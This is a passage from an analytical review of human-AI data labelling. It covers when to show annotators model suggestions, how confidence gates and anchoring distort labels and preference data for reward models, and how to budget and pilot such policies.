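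Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. Such training requires knowing each item's group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) instead limits the error rate within each group. The model then has to abstain more often on groups where it makes more mistakes, which can give those groups worse service.

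In labelling, more abstention may help such a group because it sends more of the group's items to people. Whether it does depends on whether the annotators understand those items better than the model does. If the policy also hides the model's label, annotators lose a source of information more often when judging the group's items. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) makes this objection to withholding uncertain predictions and favours showing them with a warning.

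Groups don't always differ this much. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether students will answer a question correctly. When the models abstained on 20% of predictions overall, the abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category. It varied more by school year, from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones, which a check of gender alone would have missed.

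### Shared difficulty

Even a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores rank items very well can send annotators items on which they do no better than it does. Suppose the model is right on 60% of its uncertain items. If annotators find those items no harder than others and get 90% right, having them label the items raises accuracy by 30 percentage points. But if blurred images and vague rules make the items hard for annotators too, and they get only 58% right, their work takes time and lowers accuracy by 2 points.

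Most evidence suggests that the items that are hard for a model partly overlap with those that are hard for people. On the safety questions in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, majority answers from three people were right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3%. The reported figures imply that the majority answers were right on 76% of the questions the model got right, but on only 37% of those it got wrong. A perfect rule for choosing between the majority answer and the model's on each question would still have been right on about 78%. DeepMind's unaided annotators show the same pattern when sentences are grouped by the AI's confidence instead of its errors. Their majority vote was right on about 82% of the sentences where the AI was confident and 71% where it was not, a much smaller drop than the AI's own.

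The items on which people can correct the model may also be easy ones. In a test of web searching, Xu and colleagues found 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong, all of them simple look-ups, such as the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. A gate that selects difficult questions would miss mistakes like these unless the model was unsure about them. With so few cases in each dataset, the pattern is only suggestive.

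A second model is usually worse than a person at correcting a model's mistakes, because models share more mistakes with each other than with people. In the same study of safety questions, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for two models and 0.41 for a person and a model. Chen and colleagues chose not to add a second or third model to TikTok's labelling process because it would often give the same label as the first. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a confident label is right.

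On texts from 14 studies, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with human annotators, and with each other, mostly where the annotators were also divided. This suggests that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous. But a model's uncertainty doesn't reliably identify these texts. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that annotators agreed more where two of three models were more certain, but the pattern was less consistent on a second dataset. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the spread of a model's judgements was only weakly related to the spread of people's, and on some questions the two were unrelated. Low confidence can therefore mean that the model lacks knowledge an annotator has, or that informed people would disagree about the label, and a team can't tell which from the score alone.

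## Preferences and other labels with no single right answer

The break-even rule counts correct answers, so it doesn't work when a question has no single correct answer. People who judge whether a joke is offensive, or which of two chatbot replies is better, often disagree without anyone being wrong. Companies use preferences between replies to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that the chatbot learns to write what people like.

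For such labels, an organisation often needs to know how many people would give each answer. A suggestion does harm if it moves the recorded shares away from those the same annotators would have produced alone. If a fraction s of the people who would have disagreed with the model switch to its answer, then

increase in the share giving the model's answer = s × share who would have disagreed

Showing a suggestion increases the share of people who choose it, unless nobody switches or everybody already agrees with it. Even a popular suggestion can distort the data, because the people who switch are the dissenters whose views the organisation wanted to record.

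### Suggested tags for conversations about vaccines

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara measured this effect with 410 crowd workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators chose which of 20 tags, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", applied to each excerpt. Five people annotated each excerpt in each version of the task.

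A control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's tags for every excerpt, as a plain list, as a list that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted in the form.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's tags that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
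| GPT-4's tags that all five annotators chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the annotators' majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |

The groups with suggestions took longer, possibly because they also had to rate them, and there was no sign that suggestions made anyone faster. Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, with small to medium effects, but they did no better on questions that tested basic understanding.

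The F1 score runs from zero to one and combines the share of the model's tags that the annotators also chose with the share of the annotators' tags that the model found. GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 although its tags hadn't changed. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A team that tests a model against labels its annotators produced with that model's help could therefore greatly overestimate how well the model matches human judgement.

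The suggestions also changed the labels enough that a health department could draw quite different conclusions about the conversations. Unaided annotators applied the tag "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. With GPT-4's list, annotators applied it to 19, and it tied for second most common.

Some of this shift may be an improvement. People choosing from 20 tags can easily overlook one, as Duolingo's annotators often did, and a suggestion may remind them of it. Without independent reference labels, Schroeder and colleagues couldn't tell useful reminders from anchoring. They also showed suggestions on every excerpt, so their experiment didn't test which gate would distort the labels least.

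### Missing knowledge and divided opinion

A low confidence score doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge or people disagree. Suppose a model compares two pairs of replies and gives the first reply in each pair a 55% chance of being better. In one pair, the replies recommend different doses of a drug, and almost any pharmacist would pick the second. In the other, the replies are birthday poems, and 55% of people prefer the first. Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from disagreement among people aleatoric.

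The break-even rule still applies to the drug question, and evidence such as the official dosage could help the annotator. For the poems, there is no mistake to correct, so a suggestion can only change how many people appear to like each one.

People may also disagree because the instructions are vague. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that clarifying an incomplete set of instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models. A team should therefore check its instructions before treating disagreement as a difference of opinion.

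Some answers don't reflect an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often make up a preference on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This weakens the case for preserving every recorded disagreement, but it doesn't justify showing suggestions. Annotators without an opinion may be especially willing to adopt the model's, which would make the labels more consistent but no more informative.

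Better calibration wouldn't show which items people disagree on. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item on which people split 60 to 40. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error on that item, because calibration tests usually treat the majority label as correct. But its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who disagree.

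### A 55/45 split that becomes 75/25

Suppose 55% of annotators prefer reply A and 45% prefer reply B. If the model suggests A and 20 of every 45 annotators who prefer B switch, the recorded split becomes 75/25. At the same switching rate, a pair that splits 95/5 would be recorded as about 97/3. The suggestion adds 20 percentage points to the majority on the first pair and about 2 on the second.

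If the model is unsure about the first pair and confident about the second, the uncertain-only policy shows a suggestion where it distorts the result most, while the confident-only policy shows one where it distorts the result least. This example uses a deliberately high switching rate. At the rate of about one in six from the wildlife photographs, 55% would become 62.5%. But people were more easily swayed on those photographs when they were unsure, and many people may have only a slight preference between two similar replies, so they might switch more often than that.

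Reward models can magnify the change. Most of them use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each reply a score r and assumes that

share who prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A 55/45 split corresponds to a score difference of 0.20, and a 75/25 split to a difference of 1.10, more than five times as large. The chatbot then learns that A is clearly better, even though people were almost evenly divided. Many teams train on majority votes instead of individual answers. With five annotators, A would win the vote 59% of the time without the suggestion and 90% of the time with it.

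These distortions don't cancel out over many pairs, because the same model makes all the suggestions. If it favours long replies, the data will exaggerate how much people like them. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. In samples of these pairs, they identified length as a cause of disagreement in 38% and 44% of cases, and errors in the replies as a cause in only 14% and 24%.

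### Whether low confidence identifies divided items

The argument against the uncertain-only policy assumes that models are less confident where people disagree. For preferences between chatbot replies, the evidence for this is weak. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models gave closer scores to the two replies when annotators were divided. For standard reward models, the gap between the scores was slightly worse than guessing at identifying divided pairs, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49. On one dataset, a language model acting as a judge picked a winner about equally often for divided pairs (73.8%) and pairs with a clear human preference (73.1%).

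Ni and colleagues asked language models directly what share of people would give each answer. For chatbot replies, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was at most 0.23. For hate speech, the best language model reached 0.46, and a much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels reached 0.55. Asking for the shares gave better predictions of disagreement than repeated sampling did in 95% of comparisons. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did particularly badly on the items that divided people most. The language models tested are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that better reasoning makes a model better at predicting where people disagree.

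Other tasks show a clearer relationship between model uncertainty and human disagreement. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) reports that models were less confident on texts that divided annotators, and had trouble learning the minority's answers even when the annotator of each answer was identified. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight image models with people on two picture collections. The correlation was 0.24 to 0.35 for everyday objects and animals, and 0.41 to 0.55 for facial expressions.

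So showing suggestions only where the model is uncertain probably does more damage than showing them only where it is confident, on tasks such as judging facial expressions or hate speech. For chatbot preferences, current confidence scores barely distinguish the pairs of responses that people disagree about from other pairs, and both policies would show many suggestions on the pairs people disagree about.

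Better models could make the uncertain-only policy worse for this kind of data. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of opinions instead of a single score, which raised the AUROC to between 0.58 and 0.65. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that its stated confidence matches how much annotators agree. If that works, low confidence will more reliably identify items that annotators disagree on, and an uncertain-only gate will show more of its suggestions on those items. A team could make better use of low confidence by hiding suggestions on those items and asking more people to label them.

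### Minority views on confident items

Supporters of the uncertain-only policy can reply that a team can at least use low confidence as a sign that an item may be contested. When the model is confident and annotators have seen its suggestion, the team has little reason to look for disagreement.

Suppose 80% of people find a joke harmless and 20% find it offensive, and the model confidently suggests "harmless". If those who find it offensive switch to the suggested label at the same rate as in the earlier example, only 11% of annotators will record it as offensive. The chance that all five annotators give the same answer then rises from 33% to 55%, so more than half of such jokes would appear to offend nobody.

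The image experiment shows that this could happen often. All eight models agreed where the people labelling did not on 50.4% of the pictures of objects and animals and 33.5% of the faces. The first figure is less worrying than it looks, because about 51 people labelled each of those pictures and Singh and Pakrashi counted a picture as divided if even one person differed. Many of these disagreements may be slips, since the models' majority answer matched the reference label on all but eight of the 5,044 pictures. Real differences of interpretation are more likely with the faces, where at most ten people labelled each picture.

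The models' average confidence was above 95% on 84% of the object and animal pictures and 49% of the face pictures. The average amounts of disagreement imply that these confident pictures contained about 64% of all human disagreement about objects and animals and 31% of that about faces. Each uncertain picture still drew two to three times as much disagreement on average. Showing suggestions only on confident pictures would therefore avoid the most divisive ones but still include many on which people disagreed somewhat.

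This reply is much weaker if the organisation labels confident items automatically, as it usually would under the uncertain-only policy. Automatic labelling turns the 80/20 split into 100/0, removing the minority view. Recording the model's probabilities instead of a single label would help only if those probabilities matched the share of people who hold each view.

Neither gate reliably preserves the range of opinion, so it is safer to show no suggestions for these labels. If the organisation wants annotators to see the model's output, it can collect their own answers first and keep those as the record.

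### Dividing preference pairs between people and AI

An organisation can still save labour without showing annotators any suggestions, by having AI label some preference pairs and people label the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o label every pair. They trained a reward model on those labels, then looked for pairs where its scores gave little support to GPT-4o's choice. People relabelled some of these pairs. The team then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the most strongly supported AI labels, and repeated the process.

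On a dataset of chatbot replies, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave much smaller gains.

But the team had changed the human labels before the experiment. They trained a reward model on all of the original human choices, then reversed every choice that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the labels in the first dataset and 20% in the second. They then used the altered labels both as the human answers and as the standard for measuring accuracy. Some of the reversed choices were surely mistakes, but this method would also have counted unusual preferences as wrong. The results therefore show that a few well-chosen labels can reproduce the dominant pattern in a dataset, but not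 that they preserve the range of preferences.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues defend the reversals by noting that a chatbot trained on the altered labels beat a baseline chatbot more often than one trained on the original labels did (55.7% versus 51.0% on the first dataset). But a language model judged the replies, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such a judge may favour one style of reply even where people are divided. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that the labels that were reversed had been wrong.

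The much larger project *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 500,000 preference pairs that people had fully checked and tens of millions that an automatic process had selected and corrected. In an earlier test, adding 12 million unchecked pairs barely improved the reward model, while adding checked and corrected pairs improved it steadily.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, tried to preserve differences between people. They build on *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), in which Miranda and colleagues also divided pairs between human and AI labelling. In the newer method, a small model predicts which reply a particular person would prefer, and three stronger models make the same prediction. If the small model gives reply A a probability p and the stronger models give it m on average, the expected error is

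expected error = m × (1 − p)² + (1 − m) × p²

For a pair where the small model is completely unsure, p is 0.5 and the expected error is 0.25, whatever the stronger models predict. For a pair where the small model gives A a 90% chance and the stronger models give A only 20%, the expected error is 0.65. The method would therefore ask the person about the second pair first, while a rule based on the small model's uncertainty would choose the first. The method can also prioritize people whose preferences the AI predicts badly.

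With human labels on 20% of the pairs, the method achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement from replacing all the AI labels with correct ones. Choosing pairs by the small model's uncertainty achieved 40% to 49% of it. But the reported figures imply a full improvement of only about one or two points on a 100-point scale. The "people" were synthetic profiles with preferences generated in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would predict the tastes of real annotators.

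## Annotator time, and how to set and test a threshold

A fair comparison of the policies has to include both the hours annotators spend and the errors left in the data. The budget below does this with invented figures.

### A budget for 10,000 items

Suppose a team has 10,000 yes-or-no items to label. Annotators take 45 seconds per item without a suggestion and 36 seconds with one. When annotators who would disagree with the model see its label, a fifth of them switch to it, whether or not it is right. The rule from the wildlife photographs then gives the last column of this table.

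| Model's confidence | Items | Model right | Annotators right alone | Annotators right with a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 6,000 | 97% | 92% | 93% |
| 70% to 90% | 2,400 | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Below 70% | 1,600 | 60% | 75% | 72% |

Both confidence gates use a threshold of 90%. Under the confident-only policy, annotators spend 60 hours on the 6,000 items with suggestions and 50 hours on the other 4,000. They make 420 errors in the top band, 360 in the middle and 400 in the bottom.

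| Policy | Hours | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Show all | 100 | 1,252 |
| Show none | 125 | 1,240 |
| Show after a first answer | 150 | 1,246 |
| Confident-only | 110 | 1,180 |
| Uncertain-only, confident items labelled by unaided annotators | 115 | 1,312 |
| Uncertain-only, confident items labelled automatically | 40 | 1,012 |
| Confident items labelled automatically, no suggestions on the rest | 50 | 940 |

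The third row assumes that two answers take 54 seconds and that half as many people switch. A benefit-based gate that used only an item's band would show suggestions in the top band, as the confident-only gate does.

Automatic labelling makes the largest difference. Compared with showing no suggestions, it saves 75 hours and removes 300 errors. It removes errors only because the model is more accurate than annotators on the items where it is confident. If the model were right on 88% of those items instead of 97%, automatic labelling would still save 75 hours but would add 240 errors, or one for every 19 minutes saved. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious an error is for the team.

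The order of the last two rows depends on how suggestions affect accuracy on the uncertain items. In this budget, suggestions save 10 hours and add 72 errors. If they instead raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, as quotations did for DeepMind's new fact-checkers, they would remove 240 errors. The uncertain-only policy with automatic labelling would then have the fewest errors, at 700.

### Seconds per item

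The assumption that suggestions save nine seconds is also doubtful. Annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* were no faster with suggestions, and coders in earlier work by Overney and colleagues took longer with them.

In contrast, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that 72% of its 18 annotators worked faster with suggestions when dividing ambiguous videos into labelled segments, with a median improvement of 35%. The benefit grew as they went on. The type of work may explain the difference, since a correct draft of a video's segments saves a lot of marking, while a suggested tag saves little more than a click.

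If suggestions raised the time per item from 45 seconds to 54, showing them on every item would take 150 hours instead of 100. Showing them on the uncertain items would then add 10 hours as well as 72 errors.

These times also fall with practice. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of tweets in batches. Their median time fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 by the sixth. Most of the speed-up came early, while agreement between annotators held steady, and agreement dropped sharply only after their speed had levelled off. A team that estimates from its first batch could therefore budget twice the hours it needs, and it can't rely on speed to detect falling quality.

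### Making a suggestion harder to reject

Annotators may also accept a suggestion because rejecting it takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 crowd workers. Each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told the workers on screen that the figures came from an AI, but had prepared them by hand and added errors deliberately.

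The experiment randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 fee if they were among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

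People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference after adjusting for who the annotators were and how long they took.

Making rejection more work therefore pushes annotators towards accepting suggestions, and the effect on accuracy depends on how many of the suggestions are correct. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong and accuracy still didn't fall, so the rate of mistaken rejections must have dropped by more than the rate of missed errors rose. If most suggestions were correct, as under a confident-only gate, the same push would harm overall accuracy even less, but annotators would miss more of the rare errors they are there to catch. The risk to accuracy is greatest under an uncertain-only gate on tasks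 with many possible answers, where most suggestions may be wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting is no more work than accepting.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules, which a bonus can't teach them during the task.

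Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey about AI a week or more earlier. Those with a less favourable view of it rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. But most of the suggestions in this task were wrong, so suspicion helped. Where 97% are right, the same sceptics might do worse than people who trust the model. The annotators who do best under one gate may therefore not do best under another.

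Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

### A steady run of good suggestions

In Beck and colleagues' study, the correctness of the first three suggestions had no clear effect on how participants treated the next seven. But a gate changes the proportion of wrong suggestions for much longer. In the budget above, about one suggestion in 33 is wrong under the confident-only policy, compared with more than one in four under the uncertain-only policy.

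A long run of good suggestions might lead annotators to put in less effort, as more precise AI assessments did with recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment. The economist Jason Collins writes in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI followed it blindly and didn't improve over time, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and got better at both using it and judging candidates themselves.

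Paying annotators for accuracy gets less effective as suggestions improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) explains why with a mathematical model. An annotator who accepts every suggestion is wrong only when the AI is, so careful checking earns extra money only on those items. Under simple schemes that pay for each correct label, the payment needed to keep people checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of items the AI gets wrong. With the figures in the budget, the reward per correct label would have to be about nine times as high under the confident-only policy as under the uncertain-only one to give the same incentive. As long as pay depends only on accuracy, more complicated schemes can slow this growth but can't stop it.

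Their remedy is to plant items with known answers and deliberately wrong suggestions, and to pay a bonus for each one the annotator catches. The reward for checking then depends on how many items the team plants and how much it pays, not on how accurate the AI is. If the team planted 120 such items among the 6,000 confident ones, they would take annotators just over an hour. The result assumes that annotators know the rules and respond to money, which Beck and colleagues' participants didn't clearly do. However, those participants were offered a prize for the top 10%, which is a much weaker incentive than a payment for every error caught.

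### More time instead of a suggestion

A team could also give annotators more time when the model's confidence is low. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* by asking people to predict whether a student would pass a course. All but one comparison group saw the AI's prediction along with the facts about each student. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that accuracy.

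In the first experiment, 47 people judged 36 students, with between 10 and 25 seconds for each. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions. On those eight, participants disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other students, they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had.

In the second experiment, 479 participants could see three useful facts that the AI lacked. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was below 75% and 10 seconds otherwise. Another group got the same times and also saw whether the confidence was "low" or "high".

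| What participants had | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure, with confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. Adding the confidence label helped where the AI was unsure and wrong, but no group saw the label without the change in time, so the label alone may explain the improvement. Even then, people did far worse on those items than people who never saw the AI. Overall accuracy hardly varied, because the AI's correct suggestions raised accuracy about as much as its wrong ones lowered it.

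People who got more time without an explanation agreed with the AI's confident predictions less often than the other groups (84% compared with about 88%). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that giving extra time only for the weakest predictions made the AI look worse than it was.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to how the first experiment measured adjustment. The researchers could see only whether people disagreed with the AI, so they couldn't tell whether people started from its answer and reasoned away from it, or accepted it by default unless they spotted a clear reason not to. He also argues that following an AI is reasonable when you have been told it is 85% accurate, even though the predictions in the first test were right only 58% of the time. He adds that the statistical evidence for the effect of time was weak and that the researchers hadn't registered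 their analysis in advance.

The objection is sound as a point about psychology, but it matters less for labelling. Disagreeing with the AI on the reversed predictions meant being right, so the extra time improved accuracy there. A labelling team needs to know whether people also abandon good suggestions when they have more time. The steady 10% on the other students suggests that they don't, although Collins finds that figure too low to believe. The second experiment, which is the better guide, found no overall benefit.

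In the worked budget, automatic labelling frees 75 hours, which may be better spent on second opinions. A second unaided label on all 4,000 uncertain items would take 50 hours, and a third person would need about 15 to settle the disagreements. If annotators' errors were independent, this would cut the errors on those items from 760 to about 400. The real gain would be smaller because annotators often make mistakes on the same items.

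### Running a pilot

A team can replace the invented figures with its own by showing the model's label on a random half of the items in each confidence band. The tool records the label for every item, including those where it is hidden. Experts who haven't seen the model's labels supply reference answers. For each band, the team compares accuracy and seconds per item with and without suggestions. Splitting the items by whether the model was right gives the gain from a right suggestion and the harm from a wrong one.

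Such an experiment is possible even where a person must make the decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in a Wisconsin court that randomly determined, for each case, whether a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when it was hidden and 75% when it was shown. Logging only this agreement would have made the recommendations look useful, even though they did not reduce the judge's mistakes.

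The team should choose the gate on one part of the data and test it on another, which DeepMind's researchers couldn't do with their threshold. A gate improves accuracy over the better of "show all" and "show none" only if suggestions help in some bands and do harm in others. If they help in every band, even by different amounts, the gate can save time but can't raise accuracy.

Choosing and testing a rule on a single split of the data can give a misleading result. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, study the same problem for treatments, where the choice is between a tailored rule and one treatment for everybody. They repeatedly split the data in half at random, chose a rule on one half and tested it on the other. In a trial of depression treatments where tailoring probably has no benefit, 8% of the splits showed a significant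 benefit. In job-training data to which they had added a real benefit, 11% of the splits failed to show it. Their own method divides the data into several parts, rotates which parts are used to choose the rule and which to test it, and averages the results over many random divisions.

### What random display leaves out

Showing suggestions on random items has a weakness because people change as they get used to suggestions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. If the pilot shows suggestions on half of the items, annotators get only half the exposure they would get if every item had one.

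In one of their models, people follow suggestions more as they see more of them. Over a long pilot, the estimated benefit of showing every suggestion then falls short by

(1 − share of items with suggestions) × (2 × suggestion accuracy − 1) × rise in agreement from constant exposure

If half of the items carry suggestions, 80% of those suggestions are right, and constant exposure raises agreement with them by 10 percentage points, the pilot understates the benefit by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 10, or 3 points. If people instead learn to ignore suggestions after seeing mistakes, the pilot overstates the benefit.

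Wang and Baiocchi solve this by randomising annotators instead of items. Some always see suggestions, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Comparing these groups separates the effect of a first suggestion from the effect of habit, and shows whether people have become worse at working alone. But in one set of simulations with the same 10-point rise, the design needed more than about 830 annotators to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising items did.

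Showing suggestions at random also can't reveal how annotators interpret a missing suggestion when a rule determines which ones are hidden. A sensible compromise is to randomise which items show suggestions to find a promising gate, then run that gate for several weeks with some annotators while others carry on as before. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, followed a similar sequence with fact-checkers. Before the second round, they publicly registered the policies they had chosen.

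### The number of answers a pilot needs

To compare two accuracies, a and b, a team needs roughly this many answers in each group:

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the lowest band of the budget, annotators are right 75% of the time alone. Detecting a rise to 80% takes

7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090 answers

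with suggestions and as many without. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number from different people. Beck and colleagues allowed for this by planning for 25% more, which here gives about 1,360 in each group, or 2,700 altogether. In the top band, a rise from 92% to 97% would take only about 320 in each group before that allowance, because accuracies near 100% vary less.

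Smaller effects take many more answers to detect. For the 3-point loss assumed in the budget for the lowest band, each group would need about 3,400 answers, again before the allowance.

The 2,700 answers would take about 31 hours, plus the experts' time. The lowest band has only 1,600 items, so some would need several labels, and a 5-point improvement there would prevent only 80 errors. A project of 10,000 items is too small to justify the experiment for that band alone. On a platform that labels 200,000 videos a day, with the same share in the lowest band, the same improvement would prevent 1,600 errors a day.

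### Keeping the estimates current

After the pilot, the team should keep hiding suggestions on a random share of items. Hiding them on a tenth of the items in the top band would add an hour and a half of annotator time and give 600 unaided answers, enough to measure unaided accuracy to within about 2 percentage points.

If the team labels the top band automatically, it can check the model by sending 600 of the band's items to unaided annotators, which would take seven and a half hours. If the model is right on 97% of them and its errors are independent of the annotators', the annotators should disagree with it on about 63 items, or about 108 if its accuracy has fallen to 88%. An increase that large is a reason to stop automatic labelling until experts have checked a sample.

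The team needs a new pilot whenever it replaces or recalibrates the model, because either change moves items between bands. It also needs one after changing the instructions or taking on many new annotators. Practice can make old estimates wrong even when nothing else has changed, as it did for DeepMind's fact-checkers, so the team should also repeat the comparison on a fixed schedule.
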